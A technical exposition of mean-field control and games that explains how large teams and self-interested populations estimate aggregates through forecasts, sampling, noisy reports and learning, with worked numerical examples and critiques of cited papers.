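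In all these results, n is the size of the smallest unobserved group. A calculation with two groups shows why. Let every agent have the dynamics of the original linear example, and let the cost be the average squared state and action in each group plus $4(\bar{x}^1 + \bar{x}^2)^2$. The long-run loss per step is then

$$0.538\,s^2 \sum_{g\ \text{unobserved}} \frac{1}{n_g}.$$

For groups of 20 and 2,000 agents, the options compare as follows:

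| Groups observed | States to collect per step | Loss, in units of s² |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0.0272 |
| The 2,000 | 2,000 | 0.0269 |
| The 20 | 20 | 0.0003 |
| Both | 2,020 | 0 |

Observing the small group removes 99 percent of the loss and takes 1 percent of the messages needed to observe the large group. This result depends on the cost function giving each group's average the same weight, regardless of the group's size. If the agents interacted through the plain average of all 2,020 states, the small group would contribute about 1 percent of that average's variance, and observing it would be almost useless.

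### One influential agent

In the literature, a major agent is an influential agent that forms a group of its own, such as the service company's server. The other agents are minor agents.

The team should observe a major agent's state if possible. In the two-group example, the first group has one major agent and the second has a very large number of minor agents. If the major agent's state rises by 1 and everyone observes this, the best response lowers the major agent's state by 0.763 and each minor agent's state by 0.145, so the minor agents help correct the sum of the two averages.

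If the minor agents cannot observe the major agent, and the major agent uses the ordinary gain of −0.618, the loss is 0.538s² per step, or 7 percent of the best cost. As in the earlier example with unequal weights, the major agent can avoid most of this loss by using a stronger gain of −0.854, which reduces the loss to 0.091s². Broadcasting one number per step eliminates the rest.

Observing the major agent also simplifies the calculation. A local law for the server would specify a choice for each of its six possible capacities, so there would be 6⁶ = 46,656 laws to compare. Since everyone knows the current capacity, the program compares only six actions. In the linear model, a major agent has no deviation from its group's average, so it needs no Riccati equation for deviations.

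The forecast for the minor agents now depends on the path of the major agent's state, so it is random before the system starts. This complicates the usual equations for mean-field games, which require the future path of the population. The program for teams requires only the current mixed state, so it handles major agents without change.

### Noisy reports

In many systems, agents cannot measure even their own states exactly. *Deep Structured Teams in Arbitrary-Size Linear Networks* (Arabneydi and Aghdam, 2021) studies a linear team in which each agent measures its own state with noise and receives the weighted average of everyone's measurements. With three or more agents, an agent cannot work out any other agent's measurement from this average.

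The agents estimate the average state with a Kalman filter. With equal weights and measurements equal to the state plus noise, the prediction is

$$z_{t+1}^- = (A+D)\,z_t + (B+E)\,\bar{u}_t,$$

where $z_t$ is the current estimate. When the report $\bar{y}_{t+1}$ arrives, the agents correct the prediction:

$$z_{t+1} = z_{t+1}^- + \kappa\,(\bar{y}_{t+1} - z_{t+1}^-), \qquad \kappa = \frac{P}{P+R}.$$

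P is the variance of the prediction error and R is the variance of the report's noise. A precise report moves the estimate almost all the way to the reported value, and the shift shrinks toward zero as the noise grows. A separate filter estimates each agent's deviation from the average.

The best action is $L\hat{x}^i + (\bar{L}-L)z$, where $\hat{x}^i$ is the agent's estimate of its own state. The gains are the same as when observations are exact. This separation principle lets the designer compute the filters from the noise and, separately, the control gains from the costs.

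Once an agent knows its own measurement and the average, other agents' measurements don't help it further, even though the agents' deviations are correlated because they add up to zero. A central controller with all the measurements could not achieve a lower cost. The proof relies on independent Gaussian noise with the same distribution for every agent. Without the Gaussian assumption, the strategy is still the best linear one.

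In the paper's equations, the filter's gain for the average, κ, is the same for every population size n, because P and R are both proportional to 1/n and n cancels out. In the original linear example, if measurement noise has the same variance as individual noise, κ is 0.618 for 10 agents and for 10 million. The paper's abstract contradicts these equations by saying that the gain goes to zero as the population grows. The variance of the estimation error does go to zero, as the paper's second theorem correctly states, so agents in a very large population can ignore the report and use the prediction.

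The gain would go to zero as n grew if the report had an error of fixed size, for example because all the data passed through one inaccurate meter. P would still shrink while R stayed constant, so a large team should rely almost entirely on its forecast.

### Occasional reports

If reports arrive only at some steps, the agents can skip the correction at the others and continue with the prediction. How often they need one depends on how fast errors grow between reports.

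In the original linear example, an error in the average shrinks to 38 percent of its size at each step, so most of the current error comes from the latest noise. An old report therefore contains little information about the current error. An exact report every second step removes 57 percent of the loss, but one every tenth step removes only 12 percent.

Reports are much more valuable when errors grow. In the unstable version of the example, where the average also pushes every agent's state, an unobserved error grows by 8 percent per step. An exact report resets it to zero before it becomes large. For 1,000 agents, the long-run results are:

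| Steps between reports | Loss per step, in units of s² | Loss relative to the best cost |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.016 | 1% |
| 10 | 0.049 | 3% |
| 20 | 0.217 | 13% |
| No reports | grows without limit | – |

The remedy that needs no communication is a stronger gain on each agent's own state, which raises the cost by about 6 percent. The team does better with a report every 10 steps. Larger teams can go longer between reports because their errors start out smaller. A team of a million agents needs a report only once every 60 steps to keep the loss at 3 percent.

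With finitely many states, the agents can replace the forecast with the reported distribution and continue the recursion from there. The timing of a report matters when the population is moving away from an unstable balance. Under the majority rule with 10,000 agents, a report at the start might show 5,050 agents on one side, a lead that later noise could still reverse. Eight steps later the split might be 63% to 37%, and a single report would then be enough to forecast the rest of the path.

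A collector can also broadcast the aggregate only when it differs from the forecast by more than a set amount. This reduces the number of broadcasts, but the collector still has to gather the states at every step, which usually takes more resources than broadcasting.

### Samples against forecasts

Sampling avoids most of this work, but a small sample can easily be less accurate than the forecast it is meant to improve. If 10,000 users each independently have an open request with probability 0.8, the actual share of users with open requests has a standard deviation of 0.004 around the forecast of 0.8. A random sample of 100 users estimates that share with a standard error of about $\sqrt{0.16/100} = 0.040$, so replacing the forecast with the sample estimate would make the typical error ten times larger.

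For a sample of k agents out of n, the squared error is on average

$$\sigma^2\Big(\frac{1}{k} - \frac{1}{n}\Big),$$

where σ² is the variance of one agent's state. The forecast's squared error is σ²/n. With independent agents and a correct model, a sample is therefore more accurate than the forecast only if it includes more than half the population.

The agents can use both. The errors of the forecast and the sample are uncorrelated here, so the best linear combination weights each by the inverse of its variance. If $V_f$ is the variance of the forecast's error and $V_s$ that of the sample's error, the weight on the sample and the variance of the combined estimate are

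$$\frac{V_f}{V_f + V_s} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{V_f V_s}{V_f + V_s}.$$

If users are independent, the weight on the sample is k/n, or 1 percent in the example. The estimate then adds the actual number of requests from the 100 sampled users to the forecast for the other 9,900.

Sampling becomes useful when the forecast has an error that does not average out. The cause may be a wrong transition probability, a common shock or an earlier error that has grown. The table adds such an error to the example with 10,000 users and a sample of 100, for which the sample's own error is always 0.040:

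| Typical added error in the forecast | Total forecast error | Weight on the sample | Error of the combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.004 | 1% | 0.004 |
| 0.01 | 0.011 | 7% | 0.010 |
| 0.04 | 0.040 | 50% | 0.028 |
| 0.10 | 0.100 | 86% | 0.037 |

The sample is better than the noisy report once k exceeds roughly σ² divided by the variance of the report's added error. For an added error of 0.1, 16 users are enough, whether the population is ten thousand or ten million.

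Drift has the same effect. Under the majority rule, a forecast for 10,000 agents that start exactly balanced has a standard error of 0.005 after one step and 0.051 after six. By then, a fresh sample of 100 agents is slightly more accurate than the forecast.

Sometimes it is better to use a sample to identify the common variable than to include it in a weighted average. The model then gives the forecast for that value of the variable. On the quiet and busy days from the earlier example, the probability of a request is either 0.7 or 0.9, and a sample of 100 users identifies the kind of day correctly more than 99 percent of the time. The company can then use 0.7 or 0.9 as its forecast, with an error of less than 0.005 if it has identified the day correctly.

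To set the weights, a designer has to know how inaccurate the forecast is. The designer can estimate this from past data, because the average squared difference between samples and forecasts is $V_f + V_s$. If that average is 0.0032 and the sampling variance is 0.0016, the forecast's variance is also 0.0016. If the average is no larger than the sampling variance, the data give no evidence that the forecast needs correcting.

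The same weights apply to repeated samples, which a Kalman filter can treat as noisy reports. In the original linear example with 10,000 agents and a common shock a tenth as large as the individual noise, using the forecast alone gives a loss of 0.0045s² per step, and using only a fresh sample of 100 agents gives 0.0044s². Combining the two with a filter reduces the loss to 0.0021s².

### A dispatcher that samples robots

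*Learning Approximate Nash Equilibria in Cooperative Multi-Agent RL via Mean-Field Subsampling* (Anand and Karmarkar, 2026) studies a system in which one global agent directs n identical local agents. At each step, the global agent observes its own state and the states of k local agents drawn at random. Each local agent observes its own state and the global agent's state. All agents share one reward, which is the global agent's reward plus the average of the local agents' rewards.

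The algorithm alternates between improving the global agent's policy and improving the policy that all local agents share, holding the other policy fixed each time. For the global agent, it finds a good policy in a smaller system with k local agents. It accepts a new policy only if the estimated value rises by more than a set tolerance. When the system runs, the global agent draws a new sample of k local agents at every step and applies the policy it learned in the smaller system.

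Anand and Karmarkar prove that the result is an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can increase the shared reward by more than order $1/\sqrt{k}$, apart from logarithmic factors, by changing only its own policy. The team may still be far from the best joint choice, like the two agents who each choose the number 7.

In Anand and Karmarkar's main experiment, 1,000 robots move among five zones of a warehouse, and a dispatcher chooses which zone gets priority for charging stations and loading docks. The reward is highest when the robots are in the priority zone, so the dispatcher should find the most crowded one. They test samples of 1 to 50 robots, with 15 random seeds for each size. Rewards generally rise with sample size and then level off. With a sample of 35, the dispatcher directs resources to the right zone more than twice as often as with a sample of one.

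Sampling saves computation as well as communication, and smaller samples save more because there are fewer ways to distribute the robots over the zones. With five zones, there are 1,001 ways to distribute 10 robots, about 82,000 for 35 and 42 billion for 1,000.

In a second experiment, 500 robots move along a line, starting in two clusters that hold 55 and 45 percent of them. Neural networks replace the tables, and rewards again rise with k by smaller and smaller amounts. The gains may slow because each additional robot sampled helps less in identifying the larger cluster. Sampling one robot identifies it correctly 55 percent of the time, sampling 35 about 73 percent, and sampling 75 about 83 percent.

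The experiments support the general pattern but not the size of the theoretical error bound. With the rewards and discount factor of the warehouse experiment, the theorem's error bound is about 26,000 at k = 35, although the total discounted reward cannot exceed 290. Anand and Karmarkar say they designed the simulations to test the trade-off between performance and running time, not the constants in the theorem.

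The dispatcher's policy uses only the current sample. If the dispatcher knew the robots' initial distribution, it could forecast their positions from the model and the priorities it has set, with an error of order $1/\sqrt{n}$. In the runs that the paper plots, however, the initial distribution is random, so the dispatcher needs some observations. A sample from the previous step is still informative, because a robot stays in its zone with a probability of at least 78 percent at each step. A filter that combined successive samples with the model could therefore track the robots more accurately without additional messages.

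### Averaging over a network

Without a central agent to collect a sample, the agents can estimate the average by exchanging messages. Suppose they form random pairs in each round, and both members of a pair replace their values with the average of the two. Each round leaves the population average unchanged and roughly halves the expected squared error of each agent's value. After $r$ rounds, an agent's estimate is about as accurate as the mean of a random sample of $2^r$ agents, so seven rounds are about as good as a sample of 128.

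The agents' estimates still differ, but their errors cancel exactly in the average action. In the linear example, this reduces the loss from 0.382 to 0.146 times the variance of an estimate's error. Even so, 10,000 independent agents would need 12 rounds before every action to do better than with the forecast, which requires no messages. With an added common shock a tenth as large as the individual noise, six rounds are enough.

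These numbers assume that any two agents can communicate. On a large ring where each agent repeatedly averages its value with those of its two neighbours, 100 rounds give an estimate only as accurate as a sample of about 29 agents, all nearby. If neighbours tend to have similar states, the estimate is even less accurate. Arabneydi and Aghdam suggest this kind of averaging for robot swarms, where communication is often faster than movement, so many rounds can fit between two actions.

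## Agents with their own goals: the estimate must also be an equilibrium

In a team, the designer picks the local laws and computes the forecast from them. Self-interested agents pick their own laws, and each will follow a plan only if that plan is its best response to what the others do. The forecast must therefore also match how the population behaves when every agent does what is best for itself given that forecast.

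The team's plan in the two-step service example does not meet this condition, because a user can lower its own cost by departing from the plan. Suppose each user's controller minimises that user's own cost, which is the prices it pays plus the penalty for the mismatch with the server, which every user bears equally. The team's plan gives users without a request the discount in the first step, which makes the share of open requests 0.744 in the second. A user who chooses the outside supplier instead pays 0.348 less in the first step. The higher chance of a request in the second step costs the user 0.186 on average, which leaves a saving of 0.16. With 200 users, the switch raises the expected penalty by less than 0.005.

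Every user without a request has the same incentive. If they all switch, the share rises to 0.88, and the cost per user over the two steps is 1.84 instead of 1.42. At a forecast of 0.88, a single user who went back to the discount would pay 0.13 more in prices and lower the penalty by only 0.018. The forecast of 0.88 is therefore consistent with self-interest, although every user would prefer the team's plan.

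### Best responses and consistent paths

Write $J_i(u_i, u_{-i})$ for the expected cost of agent $i$ when it uses strategy $u_i$ and the others use $u_{-i}$. A set of strategies is an ε-Nash equilibrium if every agent $i$ and every alternative strategy $u_i'$ satisfy

$$J_i(u_i, u_{-i}) \le J_i(u_i', u_{-i}) + \varepsilon.$$

No agent can then gain more than ε by changing only its own strategy. If ε is zero, this is a Nash equilibrium. The definition depends on which alternative strategies are allowed, and in particular on what a deviating agent can observe.

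To find an equilibrium in an infinite population, one starts with a guess for the whole path of the aggregate, $m = (m_1, \dots, m_T)$, and repeats two steps. The first finds one agent's best response to the path by dynamic programming:

$$V_t(x) = \min_u\Big\{c(x,u,m_t) + \sum_y P(y \mid x,u,m_t)\,V_{t+1}(y)\Big\}.$$

The second puts the resulting local laws into the forward recursion and computes the path that the population would follow if everyone used them. If Φ(m) denotes this new path, the consistency condition is

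$$m = \Phi(m).$$

A path that satisfies it is a fixed point of the loop. *Large Population Stochastic Dynamic Games* (Huang, Malhamé and Caines, 2006) calls this the Nash certainty equivalence principle.

Each pass through the loop takes little computation because the program covers the states of one agent, not the possible distributions of the population. But the loop may need many passes and may never converge.

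A production model from Huang, Caines and Malhamé (2007), in *Large-Population Cost-Coupled LQG Problems With Nonuniform Agents*, helps to explain why. Many firms sell the same product, and its price falls as their average output rises. Each firm wants its output to be proportional to the price, and it also pays for changing its output quickly. In a simplified version with one period and no cost of change, let the price be 10 − m, where m is the average output, and let each firm produce b times the price. Then

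$$\Phi(m) = b(10 - m).$$

With b = 0.5, a first guess of 0 leads to 5, 2.5, 3.75 and 3.125, and the guesses converge to 3.33. With b = 1.5, the only fixed point is 6, but a guess of 5 leads to 7.5, 3.75 and 9.4, each further from 6 than the last. A firm that expects low output produces too much, and vice versa.

Averaging each guess with the response to it solves the problem here. Starting from 5, the next guesses are 6.25, 5.94 and 6.02. The cost of changing output has a similar effect. If this cost makes each firm move only halfway from its present output to its target, the response to a change in the forecast falls from 1.5 to 0.75 times that change, and the loop converges without averaging.

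The 2006 paper gives a general condition of this kind. Let $c_1$ bound how much the best response changes per unit of change in the path, and let $c_2$ bound how much the path changes per unit of change in the response. If $c_1c_2$ is below 1, there is exactly one consistent path. For linear dynamics and quadratic costs, the 2007 paper proves under a similar condition that the loop converges to that path from any bounded, continuous starting guess, even if the agents' dynamics differ.

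Arabneydi and Aghdam point out that such conditions generally hold only over short horizons. The main alternative, which they consider often difficult to verify, is a monotonicity condition, roughly that agents prefer to avoid crowded states. The production model with b = 1.5 fails the first condition but still has a unique fixed point, because firms produce less when they expect others to produce more.

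In *Decentralized Strategies for Backward Linear-Quadratic Mean Field Games and Teams*, Si and Shi (2025) call the search for a consistent path the top-down approach. The bottom-up approach first solves the game for n agents, then lets n go to infinity. Their own method gives strategies for a finite population directly. Each agent estimates the average state as 1/n times its own state plus (n − 1)/n times the expected state of the others.

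### Two roads and a coin

Suppose that n agents choose between two roads, and that each road costs its users the share of all agents who take it. Everyone tosses a fair coin. An agent expects half of the other n − 1 agents on either road, so its expected cost on both is

$$\frac{1}{n} + \frac{n-1}{2n} = \frac{n+1}{2n}.$$

No agent can do better by choosing differently, so the coin tosses are an exact Nash equilibrium for every n.

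After everyone has chosen, the two roads usually differ in cost. If d is the share on the first road, the costs are d and 1 − d, and the expected difference is

$$2\,\mathbb{E}\,\big|d - \tfrac12\big| \approx \frac{0.8}{\sqrt n},$$

which is 0.056 for 200 agents and 0.008 for 10,000. An agent who saw the others' choices before making its own could take the emptier road and save about $0.4/\sqrt n$ on average. If deviating agents can have this information, the coin tosses are only an ε-Nash equilibrium, with ε of about $0.4/\sqrt n$.

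However, only a few agents could benefit from knowing which road will be emptier. With 200 agents, the roads typically differ by about 11 users, so the difference disappears once six users switch to the emptier road. If all 200 learned which road would be emptier and took it, each would have a cost of 1 instead of about 0.5. A planner would also gain little by splitting the agents exactly in half, which would lower the expected cost per agent by only 1/(2n), or 0.0025.

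### How much an agent can gain by deviating

The estimate leaves out two effects on the aggregate. An agent's own choice moves the aggregate, but only by an amount of order $1/n$. The other agents' independent choices make it differ from the estimate by an amount of order $1/\sqrt n$. With 200 agents on two roads, these amounts are 0.005 and 0.035.

The second is larger, so it determines the usual bound. Let $J(u; m)$ be the cost of using strategy u if the aggregate followed the estimate m exactly, and suppose that replacing the actual aggregate with m changes an agent's expected cost by at most $C/\sqrt n$. If $u_i$ is the best response to m and the others follow the equilibrium, any alternative $u_i'$ satisfies

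$$J_i(u_i', u_{-i}) \ge J(u_i'; m) - \frac{C}{\sqrt n} \ge J(u_i; m) - \frac{C}{\sqrt n} \ge J_i(u_i, u_{-i}) - \frac{2C}{\sqrt n}.$$

The middle step uses the fact that $u_i$ is optimal against $m$. As in the bound for teams, the argument compares two finite-population costs with the infinite model, but here only one agent changes its strategy.

Huang and colleagues prove a result of this form in the 2006 paper, for agents whose states move continuously under random noise and who belong to a few types. A deviating agent can lower its cost by at most order $1/\sqrt n + \varepsilon_n$, where $\varepsilon_n$ is the largest difference between a type's actual share and the share the agents assumed. If chance determines each agent's type, $\varepsilon_n$ is typically of order $1/\sqrt n$. The theorem covers deviations that use only the agent's own state. A corollary also covers deviations that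 use everyone's states, for models in which the other agents' states enter the dynamics and costs in a simpler way. The possible reduction still goes to zero, but the corollary gives no rate.

The true saving can be much smaller than the bound. Suppose an agent's loss is $(u-y)^2 + u^2$, where $u$ is its action and $y$ is the average of the others' states, which has a forecast of zero and a variance of $s^2/n$. An agent who relies on the forecast chooses $u = 0$ and has a loss of $y^2$. An agent who sees $y$ chooses $u = y/2$ and halves that loss. The average saving is $s^2/(2n)$, which is of order $1/n$ because the loss is smooth and the agent can adjust its action by small amounts.

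*Distributed Multi-Agent Decision-Making with Partial Observations*, by Huang, Caines and Malhamé, studies agents that each have only noisy measurements of their own state. *Indefinite Linear-Quadratic Partially Observed Mean-Field Game* (2025) adds common noise that the agents can infer from a public signal. It proves that the squared error of the predicted average is of order $1/n$ and that no agent can improve its objective by more than order $1/\sqrt n$, even by using every agent's observations.

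The paper applies this result to investors who divide their money between a bond and a stock without full information about the liabilities of the companies that invest for them. Each investor wants a final balance that is high but close to the investors' average. In a simulation with 5,000 investors, the average balance and the average investment stay close to their predicted paths, as expected with so many investors. The simulation does not measure how much one investor could gain by deviating.

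### Industries with many firms

Economists developed a related approximation for competing firms. *Markov Perfect Industry Dynamics with Many Firms* (Weintraub, Benkard and Van Roy, 2008) models an industry in which each firm's state is the quality of its product. Firms invest to improve quality, leave if offered enough for their assets, and enter if expected profits cover the cost of entry. The standard solution is a Markov perfect equilibrium, in which each firm reacts to the current states of all its competitors. For 20 firms with 40 possible states each, storing such a strategy would take more than 20 million gigabytes.

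In an oblivious equilibrium, a firm considers only its own state and the long-run average state of the industry. Two conditions must hold. Each firm's strategy must be optimal if the industry always stays at its average, and new firms must expect to break even (or none enter). The average must also be consistent with the strategy. If firms enter at rate λ with quality $x_e$, and $P^k(x_e, x)$ is the probability that a firm is still active and has quality x after k periods, the expected number of firms with quality x is

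$$\tilde s(x) = \lambda\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} P^k(x_e, x).$$

The average number of firms at a quality level is the entry rate times the average time a firm spends there. If five firms enter per year and each spends two years at some level, there are ten firms at that level on average. The actual number has a Poisson distribution, so its standard deviation is about 3.2.

Having many firms is not enough to make this approximation accurate. Weintraub and colleagues give the example of Microsoft in the software industry: a firm that ignores such a dominant competitor will make poor decisions, however many small firms there are. Their theorem therefore requires a "light-tail" condition. Let g(x) be the largest relative change in any firm's profit per unit of change in the fraction of firms with quality x, and let X be the quality of a randomly chosen firm. For every ε > 0, there must be a quality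 level z such that

$$\mathbb{E}\big[g(X)\,\mathbb{1}(X > z)\big] \le \varepsilon$$

for all market sizes. Firms above some level must be so rare that their combined influence is negligible, and this must remain true as the market grows.

In an example with a standard model of consumer choice, g(x) is proportional to $x^\theta$, where θ measures how strongly quality attracts customers. If quality follows a log-normal distribution with bounded parameters, the condition holds. Weintraub and colleagues say that a Pareto distribution with parameter one, which has an infinite mean, violates the condition. That is true if θ is at least 1, but for a smaller θ the mean of $x^\theta$ is finite and the condition can hold. The condition depends on the distribution of firms' sizes. It fails if a firm's size is inversely proportional to its rank, as were the weights that gave a million agents an effective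 population size of 126.

If the condition holds, the amount a firm could gain by tracking its competitors goes to zero as the market grows. This is an average over the industry states that occur in the long run, so an oblivious strategy may still be a poor one in a rare state far from the average state. The approximation also excludes tacit collusion, which depends on threats to punish a rival in situations that normally never arise.

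The number of firms needed for a good approximation varies widely. *Markov Perfect Industry Dynamics with Many Firms* (2005), the earlier version of the paper, reports that the approximation is often useful with hundreds of firms and sometimes with tens. In the 2008 version, it works well in one example where the four largest firms have nearly the whole market, but needs more than a thousand firms in another. For concentrated industries, Weintraub and colleagues propose that all firms track the dominant ones and use averages for the rest, as a team does with a major agent. They also describe a variant in which firms know the industry's initial state but never update it, which is closer to the mean-field estimate.

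### When several paths are consistent

If there is more than one consistent path, knowing the model is not enough to predict the aggregate. Suppose that agents choose between two technical standards, A and B, and that m is the share who choose A. Using A costs 1 − m, and using B costs m + 0.3, so both standards are cheaper when more agents use them. There are three fixed points:

| Share using A | Cost per agent | Why no agent switches |
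|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | B would cost 1.3 |
| 0.35 | 0.65 | Both cost the same |
| 0 | 0.3 | A would cost 1 |

Everyone would prefer the first, but if all agents expect the others to use B, each will use B too. In a team, the dynamic program would rule this out by comparing total costs.

Agents who compute different fixed points have different estimates. If half of them expect everyone to use A and the other half expect everyone to use B, half actually use each. The first group's loss is 0.5 and the second's is 0.8, although each agent has responded optimally to a consistent forecast. Adding more agents does not reduce the error, because the error does not come from random fluctuations.

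This can happen even if all agents run the same loop. A starting guess of 0.4 leads to a forecast of 1, whereas a guess of 0.3 leads to a forecast of 0. The agents therefore have to agree on the starting guess as well as the method, or someone has to announce the path. Once everyone expects the announced path, no one benefits from departing from it, so the announcement needs no enforcement. In a team, a tie-breaking rule only chooses among plans that are equally good for everyone, but in a game, agents may prefer different equilibria.

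According to the 2007 paper by Huang and colleagues, rational agents can anticipate one another only if a consistent path exists, the path is unique, and each agent has enough information to compute it. Uniqueness is not guaranteed in industry models either. Weintraub and colleagues did not find multiple oblivious equilibria in the applied problems they considered, but they saw no reason to expect the equilibrium to be unique in general.

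When several equilibria are possible, even a little information about the aggregate can be very valuable. For example, if all the other agents use the same standard, an agent can learn which standard it is by asking just one of them.

### What self-interest costs

Self-interested agents can do worse than a team even if everyone computes the same forecast. In the linear example, each agent's cost includes $4\bar{x}^2$. If one agent raises its state by a small amount δ, its own cost from this term rises by about $8\bar{x}\delta/n$, which is negligible in a large population. But every other agent's cost rises by the same amount, so the total increase is about $8\bar{x}\delta$, whatever the population size.

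A self-interested agent in a very large population therefore ignores the term and applies the gain of −0.618 to its whole state. If the initial states have mean 10, the average falls to 3.82 after one step and 1.46 after two, while a team reaches 1.46 in one step. The cost per agent of this predictable part of the average is 630 for self-interested agents and 585 for the team, a difference of 7.6 percent. Observing the average would not reduce this difference, because self-interested agents have no reason to react to the average.

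*Social Optima in Mean Field LQG Control* (Huang, Caines and Malhamé, 2012) shows how agents that optimise separately can reach the team's result. Each agent minimises its own cost plus its effect on the costs of all the others. In the example, this adds $8m_tx_t^i$ to the agent's cost at each step, where $m_t$ is the predicted average. Each agent treats the path of $m_t$ as given, and the path that results when everyone responds to it must again be the same path, which is then also the team's.

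A change in prices can have the same effect on agents who care only about themselves. In the service example, when the forecast is 0.88, a user who accepts the discount pays 0.13 more but lowers the total penalty for all 200 users by 3.7. If the company made the discount 0.17 cheaper in the first step for users without a request, the team's plan would become an equilibrium. The company would have to recover the money in a way that does not depend on users' choices.

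### Games between large teams

*Mean-Field Games Among Teams* (Subramanian, Kumar and Mahajan, 2023) studies populations of competing teams, such as the drivers of rival ride-sharing companies. Since the members of a team can change their strategies together, the appropriate solution is a team-Nash equilibrium, in which no team can gain by jointly changing its members' strategies.

They illustrate the difference with a game between a team of two players and a third player. The first member of the team chooses top or bottom, the second chooses left or right, and the third player chooses I or II. The table gives the payoffs to the three players in order, with higher numbers being better:

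| Team's choices | Third player chooses I | Third player chooses II |
|---|---|---|
| Top, left | 3, 3, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Top, right | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 5 |
| Bottom, left | 0, 0, 0 | 2, 2, 2 |
| Bottom, right | 1, 1, 3 | 0, 0, 0 |

All four outcomes with positive payoffs are Nash equilibria, because any player who deviates alone gets zero. But if the third player chooses I, the team can move together from bottom and right to top and left, which raises each member's payoff from 1 to 3. If the third player chooses II, the team prefers bottom and left. Only these two outcomes, top-left with I and bottom-left with II, are team-Nash equilibria. (The paper lists bottom-right with II as the second, but this must be a misprint, since it gives everyone zero.)

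A single agent's influence vanishes in a large population, but a team's does not, because the number of teams stays fixed. Subramanian and colleagues therefore assume that all agents observe the aggregate of every team. A coordinator for each team chooses a local law in response to these aggregates, and dynamic programming finds an equilibrium between the coordinators. Replacing the random movement of the aggregates with the mean-field recursion makes the calculation much easier, but the equilibrium becomes approximate. A team can gain at most order $1/\sqrt n$ by changing its strategy alone, where $n$ is the size of the smallest team.

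This bound requires each team's future cost in equilibrium to be a Lipschitz function of the aggregates, which is a stronger assumption than it would be for a single team. A single team's lowest cost does not jump where the team switches laws. In a game, one team may switch where it is indifferent but its rival is not, so the rival's cost can jump.

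## Learning the estimate when the model is unknown

Every forecast so far has used known transition probabilities. If a team has to estimate them from data, its errors affect the forecast in the same way for any number of agents, so they do not average out as the number grows.

Suppose the service company gives every user the discount and estimates the chance of a new request as 0.15, when it is really 0.12. It will forecast a long-run share of 0.75 instead of 0.706. This error of 0.044 is larger than the standard deviation of the actual share among 200 users, and it would be just as large with two million users. A controller can estimate the probability by watching its own user. To make the forecast error as small as the random fluctuations among 10,000 users, the controller would need about 15,000 steps in which its user has no open request. If all 10,000 controllers pooled their data,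 they would have that many observations after about five steps.

### What training has to observe

Private observations are enough in the service example because a user's transition probabilities do not depend on the aggregate. They may not be enough when the probabilities do depend on it, as in the earlier example where every agent is in state 1 at the next step with probability a + bd. If the share d has settled at 0.8, an agent is in state 1 in about 80 percent of steps, which fits (a = 0.8, b = 0) and (a = 0.4, b = 0.5) equally well. Both models forecast a share of 0.8, but a deviation from that share disappears after one step in the first model, while half of it remains in the second.

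Agents who see d during training can tell these models apart by comparing steps with high and low shares. But in a large population, d barely varies. After T steps, the standard error of b is about $\sqrt{(1-b^2)/T}$, so reducing the error to 0.1 takes about 75 steps when b is 0.5. Adding agents does not help, because it reduces the variation in d as much as the noise around it. Deliberately starting the population from different shares works much better. With 10,000 agents, one step from a share of 0.2 and one from 0.8 are enough to estimate b to within about 0.01.

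A team may therefore need more information in training than in use. It can train in a simulator, or during a trial period when a server counts every agent's state, and then run without sharing state information. Agents that never see the aggregate can check a forecast of it only by what it implies for their own states, which is the same under both models in the example above.

### Learning the value of each local law

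Arabneydi and colleagues give two learning algorithms for deep structured teams, both for agents who observe the aggregate. The first is for finitely many states and adapts Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each choice by trial and error, without estimating transition probabilities. Here the choice is a local law. The table entry Q(d, γ) estimates the total discounted cost of using the law γ now, when the aggregate is d, and the best laws afterwards. After each step, the agents update one entry:

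$$Q(d,\gamma) \leftarrow (1-\eta)\,Q(d,\gamma) + \eta\Big(c + \beta\min_{\gamma'}Q(d',\gamma')\Big).$$

The average cost c of the step and the next aggregate d′ are observed, and η is a learning rate between 0 and 1. Suppose an entry is 4.0, the step costs 0.8, and the lowest entry at the next aggregate is 3.5. With β = 0.8 and η = 0.1, the new entry is 0.9 × 4.0 + 0.1 × (0.8 + 2.8) = 3.96.

Every entry converges to its true value with probability one if the agents try every law at every aggregate infinitely often and the learning rates for each entry have an infinite sum but a finite sum of squares, as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on do. Choosing the law with the lowest entry then performs as well, in the limit, as the best deterministic strategy.

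The second condition is hard to meet outside a simulator, which can start directly from a state where none of the 200 users has an open request. Even under the constant law that keeps demand lowest, the long-run chance of that state is about 1 in $10^{41}$. A company that only wants good performance from its usual starting point can ignore that state. The agents also have to experiment together, using a shared random number or an instruction from a coordinator, because an entry describes what happens when everyone follows the same law.

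For agents without sharing, the paper sketches an approximation that uses a grid of distributions. Its performance should approach that of the original algorithm as the grid becomes finer and the population grows, but the paper gives neither a full procedure nor a separate proof. Learning is difficult here because each update needs the next aggregate, and agents who cannot observe it would have to compute it from transition probabilities they do not know.

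Training with the aggregate avoids this problem. The designer can run the learned strategy once on a large simulated population, record the law it selects at each step, and install the recorded sequence in every controller.

### Learning the two gains

The second algorithm is for linear dynamics and quadratic costs, where the agents need only two gains, one on deviations and one on the average. It is a policy gradient method that changes the gains slightly, measures the effect on the cost, and moves the gains in the direction that lowers it.

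Suppose the current gain on deviations is −0.4 in the original linear example. Each run adds either 0.15 or −0.15 to it at random. The deviations' cost per step is then $2.43s^2$ or $1.63s^2$, respectively, so the estimated slope is (2.43 − 1.63)$s^2$/0.3, or about $2.7s^2$. Since the slope is positive, the algorithm lowers the gain, towards the optimum of −0.618. Each run also perturbs the gain on the average, independently of the first perturbation. Since the deviations and the average contribute separately to the cost, perturbing both gains at once adds noise to the slope estimates but no bias.

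Arabneydi and colleagues state that the learned strategy's performance converges to the optimum with probability one. They assume bounded coefficients, independence across agents, and the conditions that make the known-model problem solvable. The initial states and the noise must also vary in every direction, because otherwise some entries of the gains might never affect the cost. But the algorithm as written uses a fixed step size and a fixed number of runs per iteration. Random errors in the estimated slopes therefore persist, so exact convergence would require smaller steps or more runs as training continues.

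The simulation is consistent with this. Ten energy users with unequal weights observe their weighted average and apply the algorithm, using 100 runs of 10 steps in each iteration. The gains come close to their optimal values after a few thousand iterations. (For the cost as stated, the optimum for the average is −0.854. The parameter list also includes a weight on the average action that the stated cost omits, and with it the optimum would be −0.766.)

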